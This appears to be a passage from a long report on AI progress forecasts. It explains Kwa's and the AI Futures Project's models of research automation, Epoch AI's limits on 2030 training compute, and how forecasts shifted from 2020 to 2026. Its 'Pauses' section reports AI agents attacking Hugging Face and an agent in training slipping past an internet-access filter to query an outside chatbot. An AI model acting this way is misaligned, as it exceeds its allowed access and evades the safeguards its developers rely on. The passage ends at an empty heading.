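Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points. If an automated coder corresponds to ten times today's revenue, the historical pattern puts it 15 points, or one year, away. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. At fivefold, the same revenue would be 21 points away. They acknowledge that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers, and that it might not grow exponentially with ability even if those stayed fixed. The revenue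 that marks an automated coder is also a guess, which makes this the weakest of the three methods.

All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo counts this as some reason for confidence. He did not work out the results before choosing his inputs. But the methods are not independent, because they share the same projections of computing power and staff, and the same people chose the parameters. Lifland and colleagues admit that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift inputs.

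### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa found the AI Futures Model, with its 33 parameters, too hard to understand. The simpler model he published at METR has eight and consists of two equations:

dS/dt = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E_half))

S is software efficiency, C is compute, and C × S is effective compute. L is the number of human researchers, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each one gets L ÷ (1 − f) of human effort. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra compute, respectively, speed up software progress. β sets how much harder it becomes to find improvements as software gets better.

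In the second equation, σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. E_half is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how steeply the automated share rises. Kwa usually quotes 1/v. Raising the automated share from 50% to 73% takes e^(1/v) times as much effective compute.

| Quantity | Kwa's range or assumption |
|---|---|
| Software efficiency growth, January 2026 | 5x a year |
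| Compute growth | 2.6x a year until 2029, then slowing to 1.25x by 2058 |
| Human researchers | double every year until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
| Automated share f, January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's part of the returns, α ÷ (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Total returns, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |

Automation feeds back into the first equation only weakly. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.2 and ζ about 0.7. Raising the automated share from 50% to 90% gives each remaining task five times as much human effort, but this speeds up software progress by only about 1.4 times, compared with 1.9 times from one year's growth in compute. Diminishing returns counteract both effects. Once software is 100 times better, each further percentage gain is between 4 and 100 times harder, depending on β.

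Kwa ran simulations with values drawn at random from these ranges, and the median date for 99% automation was in 2032. Steeper diminishing returns and a slower rise in automation delayed that date most. Labour's part in research made little difference, because automation and compute both add a lot to research anyway.

Most of Kwa's simplifying assumptions were deliberately conservative, including the absence of superexponential growth. An exception is his assumption that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of compute, and vice versa. The AI Futures Project instead assumes that a company with unlimited compute and a fixed staff would still make only limited progress. Kwa replies that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period that matters, so the choice between these assumptions has little effect.

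### The two models as one equation

Kokotajlo's doubling uplift and Kwa's S-shaped curve look like different theories, but one implies the other. Kwa's curve can be rearranged to give the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks:

f ÷ (1 − f) = (E ÷ E_half)^v

His uplift is 1 ÷ (1 − f). Subtracting one gives f ÷ (1 − f), so

uplift − 1 = (E ÷ E_half)^v

Uplift minus one is therefore a power of effective compute. If effective compute grows at a steady rate, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate, which is exactly what Kokotajlo assumes. Kwa's starting values, 5x a year for software and 2.6x for compute, multiply to 13x a year. A five-month doubling time means that uplift minus one grows 2^(12/5), or 5.3-fold, a year. Then

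v = ln 5.3 ÷ ln 13 ≈ 0.65, and 1/v ≈ 1.54

That is at the fast end of Kwa's range of 1.5 to 4.2. METR's David Rein thinks the range should start at 2.1, which would put Kokotajlo's median outside it.

For each value of 1/v, the table gives the implied doubling time and the growth in effective compute needed to go from 2x to 20x uplift and from 50% to 99% automation.

| 1/v | Doubling time of (uplift − 1) | 2x to 20x uplift | 50% to 99% automation |
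|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.9 months | 1.9 OOMs | 3.0 OOMs |
| 2.1 | 6.8 months | 2.7 OOMs | 4.2 OOMs |
| 2.85 (midpoint) | 9.2 months | 3.6 OOMs | 5.7 OOMs |
| 4.2 | 13.6 months | 5.4 OOMs | 8.4 OOMs |

With Kokotajlo's inputs, an automated coder needs about 100 times the effective compute of the models of August 2026. If leading runs in late 2026 use between 6e26 and 3e27 FLOP, as extrapolations from older models suggest, an automated coder would need roughly 6e28 to 3e29 FLOP with 2026 software. Over 21 months at Kwa's rates, software improves about 17-fold and physical compute grows a little over fivefold, so the run itself would use only about 3e27 to 2e28 FLOP.

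For 99% automation, the same inputs give 3.1 orders of magnitude and a date in 2029, while Kwa's median is 2032. Most of the gap arises because his middle values for 1/v imply slower automation and he expects compute growth to slow after 2029.

The number of OOMs also depends on how fast effective compute is growing, which the two groups seem to measure on different scales. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters has said that their model treats GPT-5 as having 10,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4. The two models came out 29 months apart, which implies about 45-fold growth a year. Kwa's 13-fold annual growth would have given about 500 times over the same period. At 45-fold, a five-month doubling time implies a 1/v of 2.3, well inside Kwa's range, and the automated coder is 2.9 OOMs away instead of two. The date doesn't change, because effective compute also grows faster, but combining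 an OOM figure from one model with a growth rate from the other would give the wrong answer.

### Does uplift narrow the range?

In February, Kwa claimed that rough estimates of uplift could give a much narrower range of dates than time horizons could. A forecaster at the AI Futures Project was sceptical because there was so little evidence about current uplift or its trend. The forecaster also thought Kwa's model was implausibly confident that 99% automation would arrive before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was more uncertain than his simulations.

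He defended the method with a rough check against past growth. He took an uplift of 1.6x at the start of 2026 from the AI Futures Model and assumed that AI could do at most 20% of the tasks a year earlier, which implies an uplift of at most 1.25x. Uplift minus one therefore grew at least 2.4-fold in a year, doubling in 9.5 months or less. The forecaster replied that the 1.6x should have been 1.8x, which lowers the maximum doubling time to about seven months.

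If effective compute grew 13-fold, that would rule out any 1/v above 2.2, or about three quarters of Kwa's range. But nobody had measured the 1.8x or the 20%. Kwa had written that he could not properly test the model on data from before 2026, because AI automated so little research before 2025. His check is better evidence against very slow automation than for any particular rate, because the curve cannot be very flat if automation was minimal in early 2025 and substantial in 2026.

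The forecaster also pointed out that both models assume the rest of the curve has the same shape as the part already observed, a problem that better surveys would not fix. Early automation may have covered tasks that are unusually easy to specify and check, in which case each later doubling of uplift would take more effective compute than the last. By August the AI Futures Project had nevertheless made uplift its preferred method. Brendan Halstead, the third author of the update, lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly to allow for unknown errors in the model.

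### Data and other limits outside the equations

Neither model includes training data as a separate input. The AI Futures Project in effect assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms. In December, Lifland set his own median at mid-2032, later than the model's late 2030, because he was concerned about data and the possibility of unknown mistakes.

For an automated coder, the scarce data are probably practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Past growth in uplift reflects how fast companies could produce those tasks. If the supply of new tasks falls behind, uplift could grow more slowly even if effective compute, measured by benchmark scores, kept growing at the same rate. A forecaster could allow for this with a larger 1/v.

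Kokotajlo names two other possible limits: current models can't keep learning on the job, and they need far more data than people do. He isn't sure that AI has to overcome either before it can automate most research. Halstead suspects the bottleneck could be trustworthiness, meaning whether a model reasons soundly and does what its developers intend. Any such problem has already reduced the uplift people report, so the trend partly includes it. But if trustworthiness improves more slowly than technical skill, it would limit uplift more over time.

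### A first test against new evidence

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project compared its August forecasts with METR's finding of an acceleration at Anthropic, mostly due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret this finding to mean that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three versions, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

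The forecasters responded by keeping only the simulations that matched the 1.7x speed-up. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher, a stronger milestone than the automated coder, is February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2x speed-up in May gives a later date, because growth since then looks less steep. Filtering is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise, but it selects the extreme tail of a model that had just failed, and it assumes that the parameter values were wrong and the equations were sound. The forecasters looked for the cause of the failure but reached no firm conclusion. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the commentator behind thezvi, agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

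The 1.7x is also hard to reconcile with Kwa's ranges. In his first equation, an uplift of 2x speeds up software progress by at most 2^0.35, or 1.27 times. Reaching 1.7 requires an uplift of at least 4.6x, or about 14x if α is 0.2. The required uplift is probably even higher, because AI didn't speed up the growth of training compute, so software must have accelerated by more than overall progress did. Either programmers at Anthropic already get an uplift far above 2x, or extra labour matters more for research than Kwa assumed, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks. If uplift is already 4.6x, Kokotajlo's 20x is about 1.1 OOMs of effective compute away instead of two.

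The last of these explanations has some support. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's scores made a similar jump in late 2025, and the blogger suggests this may be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later. If so, the jump is a one-off and provides little evidence about uplift.

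Outsiders can't easily decide between the two without the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra agrees the debate needs much more and better concrete evidence. Measuring uplift at Anthropic directly every few months would help most, because it would show whether uplift keeps doubling, as the models in this section require, or rose only once because of a gain from reinforcement learning.

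## How much compute one training run could use by 2030

Kwa's model and the AI Futures Project's model both assume that companies will keep adding computing power for years. Whether they can depends on money and several physical limits. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the largest training run possible in 2030 under four of these limits: electricity, chip production, training data, and the time signals take to travel between chips.

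### Four ceilings

American data centres had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts (GW) in 2024. At 15% growth a year, they would have about 90 GW by 2030. Epoch AI expected non-AI computing to take 60 GW of this, leaving 30 GW for AI. It guessed that the best-supplied company would control a third of the AI capacity and could put 80% of its share into one run, which comes to about 8 GW. Allowing for uncertainty at each step, the range for one run is 2 to 45 GW, enough for 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP.

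A single campus would probably supply only 1 to 5 GW, so a larger run would have to link several sites. Epoch AI calculated that if a fibre loop connected all the main American data-centre hubs, chips would need about 110 milliseconds to synchronise after each model update. That delay would still allow a run of about 6e31 FLOP over 300 days, but the cables could carry only enough data for runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP.

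Epoch AI measured chip supply in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024) that would match a group of chips' total speed. The bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and the advanced packaging that joins the two. Silicon was not scarce, since two million H100s would use only about 5% of the yearly output of the production lines that make them. Epoch AI expected memory and packaging capacity to let chip production grow by 30% to 100% a year. It then assumed that one company would own 10% to 40% of the world's AI chips, use most of them for training, and train for two to nine months. Its median estimate was that a single run could use 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9e29 FLOP.

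The data ceiling comes from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, which recommends about 20 tokens of text per parameter. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, D tokens then give

training FLOP = 6 × D × (D ÷ 20) = 0.3 × D²

The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens, enough for a training run of 8e28 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the supply is equivalent to 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens after adding images and video and allowing for repetition and filtering. At the 240 tokens per parameter that Nesov suggests for some mixture-of-experts models, the indexed web would support only about 6e27 FLOP without repetition. Epoch AI's estimate leaves out model-generated data, which reinforcement learning relies on and which could raise the limit considerably.

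The last ceiling exists because some training steps must happen one after another. Each batch of data must pass through every layer of the model and back before the next batch can start. A larger model has more layers and needs more batches, so beyond some size the run cannot finish in time, however many chips it uses. Epoch AI put the minimum delay at about 110 to 440 microseconds per layer for each batch, and took 60 million tokens, the rumoured maximum for GPT-4's training, as the basic batch size.

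| Limit | Largest run in 2030 (80% interval) |
|---|---|
| Power | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP |
| Chip production | 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP |
| Data | 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP |
| Signal delay | 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP |

Taking all four limits together, Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power likely to be the first limit and chips the second. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year at the time, and that trend would lead to almost exactly the same figure. The study therefore suggests that the trend could last until 2030, but it does not show that companies would pay for it.

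### From gigawatts to FLOP

An H100 draws 700 watts. Epoch AI roughly doubled this to include the rest of the server and the network, then added 20% for cooling and power distribution, for a total of about 1,700 watts per chip. This is consistent with its later finding, listed in *AI energy use*, that the chips use about 40% of the power in AI data centres.

Chips also do less useful work than their peak speed suggests. Epoch AI assumed 40% of peak, which can be checked against Llama 3.1 because Meta disclosed the hardware. Meta trained the model for 72 days on 16,000 H100s, which would need about 27 megawatts. If each chip has a peak speed of 1e15 FLOP per second and runs at 40% of it, the total is 16,000 × 1e15 × 0.4 × 6.2 million seconds, or about 4e25 FLOP. That matches the model's known training compute.

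For 2030, Epoch AI made two changes. It expected chips to do four times as much per watt, and it expected companies to train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes at 2e15 FLOP per second, twice its 16-bit speed. The calculation for one gigawatt is then

1 GW ÷ 1,700 W × 4 ≈ 2.4 million H100-equivalents

2.4 million × 2e15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.9e21 FLOP per second

1.9e21 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.6e26 FLOP per day

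| Power | 100-day run | 300-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 1.6e28 | 5e28 |
| 5 GW | 8e28 | 2.4e29 |
| 8 GW | 1.3e29 | 4e29 |
| 45 GW | 7e29 | 2e30 |

A company short of power can therefore train for longer, but developers rarely want to because methods improve while they wait. Epoch AI thought runs of more than a year were unlikely.

The switch to 8-bit numbers also makes forecasts harder to compare. The same chips do about twice as many operations in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so a forecaster who assumes 16-bit training will estimate about half as many FLOP for the same cluster as one who assumes 8-bit.

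### The 2025 update and a possible slowdown

In September 2025, Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* lowered the figure slightly, to about 1e29 FLOP. The update assumes that current trends continue, which would require clusters costing more than $100 billion. Epoch AI considered power unlikely to hold back training before 2028 and thought any shortage after that could be solved, for example with solar panels and batteries or off-grid gas generators. The full report, *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, puts the cost of the clusters at about $200 billion. That spending would be justified if AI companies' revenue kept tripling each year, since revenue would then exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030.

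Epoch AI also found that the length of leading training runs seemed to have settled at about two months. With the conversion above, 1e29 FLOP takes about 10 GW over two months, compared with 6 GW over 100 days. Runs this short remove much of the room for larger training runs that the 2024 study found.

Dean (2025) made a more aggressive forecast in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*. He expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, with better chips contributing a factor of 1.35 a year and higher production a factor of 1.65. The leading company's share would grow from about 5% to between 15% and 20%, giving it about 10 GW. In the scenario, that company finishes a training run of 4e27 FLOP in February 2026 and one of 2e28 FLOP in March 2027, both in 16-bit arithmetic.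 It then uses most of its chips for experiments and generating training data, and does no more large pretraining runs.

Dean also expected growth in AI chip production to slow after 2027. Production could expand quickly only while AI chips used a small part of the world's advanced factory capacity. Once they used a large part, production would grow by a factor of about 1.25 a year. With better chips as well, computing power would grow about 1.7-fold a year.

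Nesov reached a similar conclusion from the cost of training systems. In *Slowdown After 2028*, he calculates that the computing power of leading systems grew about 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2026, while their cost grew 2.35-fold a year. A system for 2026 costs $22 billion to $28 billion and can train a model with 4e27 FLOP. On the same trend, a system for 2028 would cost $140 billion and train a model with 5e28 FLOP, and one for 2030 would cost $770 billion. Nesov doubts that anyone could pay that unless AI had passed important capability thresholds by then.

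If budgets stop growing, training systems will speed up only as fast as computing power per dollar improves, about 1.4-fold a year. Their speed would then double about every two years instead of in less than seven months, which is 3.7 times slower. One commenter replying to Nesov worked from chip supply instead and expected growth of about 1.56-fold a year, which is 2.8 times slower. Another reply was that Nvidia's large profit margins would probably shrink, which could cut the cost of data centres by 30% to 60%. Nesov answered that even a 60% saving equals only about 2.8 years of growth at the slower rate.

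Nesov's and Dean's estimates for 2030 are fairly close to Epoch AI's. If a company built Nesov's $140 billion system in 2028 and spent the same amount again in 2030, it could train a model with about 1e29 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or 2e29 in 8-bit. Training compute that grew 1.7-fold a year from Dean's March 2027 run would also reach about 1e29 FLOP in 16-bit by early 2030. Most of the slowdown that Nesov and Dean describe would come in the 2030s. Their agreement with Epoch AI is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be, because both take their rate of chip improvement from Epoch AI.

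### Clusters and spending in late 2026

Some of these forecasts are now old enough to check. Nesov expected OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and Epoch AI projected that it would have 1.0 million by November. Dean expected a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI counted roughly 15 million delivered by late that year, a little behind his forecast.

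As of November 2026, the largest AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It belongs to SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, and Epoch AI projected that it would have 1.1 million H100-equivalents from July. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The sites now under construction imply slower growth, with one doubling every ten months. Epoch AI projects that Google DeepMind's Goodnight site will reach 2.0 million in October 2027 and that Meta's Hyperion will reach 3.7 million in January 2028.

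Longer construction times were one reason to expect a slowdown. Epoch AI argued that data centres of more than 1 GW typically take several years to build, citing Hyperion, which Meta then expected to open in late 2029 or 2030. The newer projection for January 2028 suggests that companies can build faster, at least for the first part of a site.

Power has also grown faster than the 2024 study assumed. Epoch AI had expected the United States to have about 30 GW of AI capacity in 2030. The world already had about that much in the last quarter of 2025, and in an earlier count American sites held about three quarters of the computing power in AI supercomputers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's internal forecast is for a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 GW in 2025. Some outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. If those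 plans hold, a leading company would have as much power by about the end of 2027 as Epoch AI's central estimate projected for 2030. But plans can slip, and Stargate, OpenAI's American building programme, had only 0.3 GW running in April 2026, out of more than 9 GW planned by 2029.

Chip supply has grown about as fast as forecasters expected, despite shortages of memory and packaging. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the chips themselves improved by 35% to 45% a year, production must have grown by roughly 75% to 85% a year, in the upper part of the range Epoch AI gave in 2024.

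Money looks like the tighter constraint from here on. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI calculated in June that, from the third quarter of 2026, the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash their businesses generate. They would then need to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings to keep expanding. In August, Epoch AI studied Anthropic's building plans and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The two findings are compatible, because investors may be willing to fund this growth for a year or two but not until 2030.

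### What clusters could train and what companies have trained

By the conversion above, 1.1 million H100-equivalents could do about 8e27 FLOP in 100 days of 8-bit training, or 4e27 in 16-bit. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is still Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP. A single site could therefore support a run about 8 to 15 times as large as any publicly known one.

Part of this gap may come from secrecy about recent runs, but developers also have good reasons not to put a whole cluster into one model. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Cursor and Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that large AI developers have typically used 60% to 80% of their compute to run models for users, and experiments take much of the rest. Running AI agents inside the company also uses a growing amount of compute. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently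 doubling about every month.

Forecasts for 2030 based on power or chip supply estimate how large a training run a company could attempt if it made that run its priority. The best use of a large cluster may instead be many smaller runs. OpenAI, for example, chose to train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

### Pauses

In 2026, companies also began to hold back training for safety reasons. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, also from August.

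OpenAI went further in September. An agent in a training run had got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a pause of all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools. It said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. Reuters reported that it also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

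A pause of this length barely changes the compute available in 2030. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a three-month delay makes a run at any given date about 30% smaller, and a one-year delay makes it 75% smaller. The lasting effect is smaller than this, because builders keep adding chips and power during a pause. A company that stopped training in 2027 and resumed in 2029 could immediately start a run as large as its new clusters allowed.

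Pauses have more effect on what kind of training companies do. OpenAI stopped training with tools, which is how models learn to write and test code. A company could have enough hardware for an automated coder and still be unwilling to run the stage of training that produces one. "Plausibly reachable" is therefore best taken to mean that a company would have the hardware and money for the run if it chose to do it. Whether companies will choose to, or governments will let them, is a separate question. The answer is less certain than in 2024, when Epoch AI had to consider only investors' willingness.

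### Low, central and high figures

The hardware in the table assumes 8-bit training, 40% of peak speed and the chip efficiency that Epoch AI expected for 2030.

| Case | Training compute in 2030 | Hardware needed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2e28 FLOP | 3 million H100-equivalents (about 1.2 GW) for 100 days |
| Central | 1e29 FLOP | 14 million H100-equivalents (about 6 GW) for 100 days |
| High | 1e30 FLOP | 72 million H100-equivalents (about 31 GW) for 200 days |

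Reaching the low figure would take less hardware than Epoch AI projects Hyperion will have in January 2028. The figure would apply if investors stopped funding larger clusters around then, or if companies kept building but used the chips mainly for customers, experiments and agents. It also allows for a pause of several months. A lasting ban on large runs would make the figure smaller, but nobody can estimate by how much from supplies of chips and power.

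The central figure is Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, which still looks reasonable. Companies have been adding power faster than Epoch AI expected in 2024, which would justify something nearer 2e29, but the largest known run is far smaller than existing clusters would allow. These two considerations roughly cancel out. A budget that stayed flat after 2028 would be enough for the central figure, provided that companies had reached Nesov's $140 billion by then.

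Training compute will reach the high figure only if its growth does not slow. If it grows four- to fivefold a year from Grok 4 in July 2025, the largest run will use between 5e29 and 1.6e30 FLOP by July 2030. At Nesov's prices, the cluster for a run of 1e30 FLOP would cost about $340 billion in 2030. If the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.3-fold a year from 15 million in late 2025, as Epoch AI expects, the run would occupy about a sixth of the stock at the end of 2029. One company could plausibly control that many chips, but it would have to commit them to a single model for more than six months.

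## How the estimates were revised from 2020 to 2026

Estimates of the largest possible training run in 2030 have hardly changed since 2024. Forecasts of when AI will be able to do AI research have changed much more, by up to two decades since 2020. They have usually moved earlier, although the forecast from one prominent model moved five years later before moving earlier again.

A forecast date depends on how much effective compute the milestone requires, how fast effective compute grows, and how much AI speeds up that growth before the milestone arrives. A forecaster can therefore move the date earlier without lowering the compute requirement. Up to the end of 2025, most changes in forecast dates came from new growth rates and new assumptions about how AI speeds up research.

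The table gives the main revisions. Dates in different rows are often not comparable because the milestones differ. For example, the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was built around a superhuman coder. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) defines this as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. A superhuman coder is somewhat more capable than the automated coder, the milestone the project uses now. John Crox's entry is a rerun of Davidson's model with newer data, not a separate forecast.

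| Date | Forecaster | Milestone | Before | After | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Cotra | Transformative AI | – | 2050 | First estimate from the biological anchors |
| 2022 | Cotra | Transformative AI | 2050 | 2040 | Her personal forecast |
| 2023 | Davidson | AGI | 2053 | 2043 | AI speeds up research before it can do all of it |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Start of runaway progress | 2027 | 2028 | His view while the team wrote *AI 2027* |
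| May 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | Substantial chance by 2027 | Lower but still substantial chance | Corrections after feedback |
| 2025 | Crox, using Davidson's model | AGI | 2043 | 2030 | Faster growth of effective compute |
| December 2025 | AI Futures Model, Lifland's settings | Superhuman coder | January 2027 | December 2031 | Mainly a weaker effect of AI on research |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Faster growth of time horizons; a shorter horizon required |
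| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth of time horizons |
| August 2026 | AI Futures Project | Automated coder | April dates | Slightly earlier | Requirement also set from coding uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 | Probably 2027 | METR's findings at Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2030 | 2027 | METR's findings at Anthropic |

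Accounts of the early dates differ by a few years. Astral Codex Ten says that Davidson's work moved the median for AGI from 2053 to 2043, while the AI Futures Project gives 2050 for Cotra and 2040 for Davidson. The 2053 date may come from applying Cotra's method to AGI, which Davidson assumed to need ten times as much compute as transformative AI. At the growth rate they both expected, compute would grow tenfold in about two years. Astral Codex Ten does not give Cotra's reasons for moving to 2040, so any of the three causes could explain the change.

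### The growth rate that Cotra and Davidson missed

Davidson got an earlier date than Cotra despite assuming a higher requirement, so a forecast date depends heavily on the other inputs.

In 2025, Crox tested two of those inputs by comparing the growth rates that Cotra and Davidson had assumed with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and with AI companies' plans for the next few years. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year in Epoch AI's data, according to Scott Alexander's 2026 article in Astral Codex Ten.

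| Yearly growth | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | about 2.8x | 3.6x |
| Software efficiency | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x |

The 2.8x is the total divided by the software rate. Measured in orders of magnitude, software accounts for about three quarters of the gap. Cotra and Davidson's estimates of spending and FLOP per dollar were close, which Alexander considers impressive given how much companies have since spent on data centres. Their estimates left out the length of training runs, which also grew.

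Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to the requirement at about twelve OOMs. Crossing it would take 22 years at a constant growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, and less than 12 years at 10.7-fold. These figures leave out any help from AI. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, which includes that help, the predicted date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Alexander mentions no change to the 1e36 requirement, but at least one rerun with newer data lowered the thresholds for the early stages of automating research, so growth rates may not account for all 13 years. The AI Futures Project reports that updated versions of Davidson's model give medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and attributes this to compute and algorithms improving faster than he expected.

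### Why the software rate was so low

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on the other main parts of her model. Her main source was the AlexNet study by Hernandez and Brown, whose result amounts to a gain of 1.7 times a year. She also had a summary of an older survey of six fields, in which the halving time ranged from 13 to 36 months, equivalent to gains of 1.9 to 1.3 times a year.

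She then chose a rate near the slow end because both studies covered narrow problems with clear scores, which large groups of researchers could work on directly. Nobody could work directly on a transformative model that did not yet exist, and such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. These reasons were sensible, but the adjustment made her estimate less accurate. Lowering the software rate from 1.7 to 1.3 explains a little under a third of the error, and the rest came from the evidence, since even 1.7 is far below 3.

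Alexander blames the choice of AlexNet, which was an easy target by the time of the study. Leading language models still had much more room to improve. Cotra did say that many readers would want to change her figure and that some would reasonably want a faster one.

The blogger nostalgebraist had identified the weakness years earlier. He argued that Cotra's model, despite its detail, rested mostly on the assumption that computing power would keep getting cheaper in line with Moore's law. If it does, any finite compute requirement eventually becomes affordable, even one based on evolution. He briefly added that the algorithmic forecast deserved even less trust, quoting Cotra's remark that she had spent little time on it.

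Alexander never found the Moore's law objection convincing, since every forecast has background assumptions and this one held long enough. But he agrees with the broader point that a complicated model can depend on one or two numbers, and that some of Cotra's numbers were rough guesses. The number that mattered most was the one nostalgebraist had mentioned as an aside.

The corrected rate is also uncertain. Estimates of software progress range from about twofold to more than tenfold a year, depending on the method, and Crox's threefold is in the lower part of that range. If software improved 2.2-fold a year, effective compute would grow about 8-fold a year, and twelve OOMs would take over 13 years. If software improved tenfold a year, they would take less than eight years.

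Crox's result has not been confirmed as a forecast. AI that can do all cognitive tasks has not arrived, and Alexander likes 2030 because it "matches the current vibes". Crox checked the growth of compute and software against data, but the compute requirement has not been tested, and quite different values for it lead to similar dates. Kokotajlo's 2023 run of the same model gave 2028 with a requirement more than six orders of magnitude lower, although he also changed other settings.

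### Five years later, mostly without new evidence

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 revision went in the opposite direction. The model behind *AI 2027* had forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027 with Lifland's median settings, and the new model forecast one in December 2031. The project divided this five-year difference among four changes. The last column of the table assigns each change to one of the three causes.

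| Change | Delay | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| New parameter values, mostly for how time horizons grow | about 1 year | Requirement |
| Smaller speed-up from AI before it can do all coding | about 2 years | How AI speeds up research |
| Slower projected growth in the leading company's compute and staff | about 1 year | Growth of effective compute |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | about 1 year | How AI speeds up research |

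Three of the five years therefore came from modeling research progress differently. The old model assumed software progress never got harder, so if AI made researchers twice as productive, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. The forecasters had not noticed this assumption. Once they corrected it, the same help from AI produced a boost that fades as easy improvements run out.

The old model also overestimated the speed-up from partly capable AI. It assumed that a system halfway to a superhuman coder, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, would provide half of the final speed-up on a logarithmic scale, or 5x if the final speed-up were 25x. About half of the difference between the old and new values came from a bug in how the old model calculated these intermediate speed-ups, and the rest from an optimistic choice of method.

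Only about 0.6 years of the delay came from slower AI progress, because time horizons at 80% success had grown more slowly than the forecasters expected. That figure did not account for Claude Opus 4.5's strong result at 50% success. The forecasters said that improvements to their forecasting model had changed their views more than new observations had.

The forecasters' own estimates changed less than the model's. When *AI 2027* came out, Lifland's model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030 because he expected the model to have mistakes he had not found. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the start of runaway progress moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team wrote the scenario. He later followed the new model, despite his intuition that an automated coder could not be more than five years away.

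### The revisions of 2026

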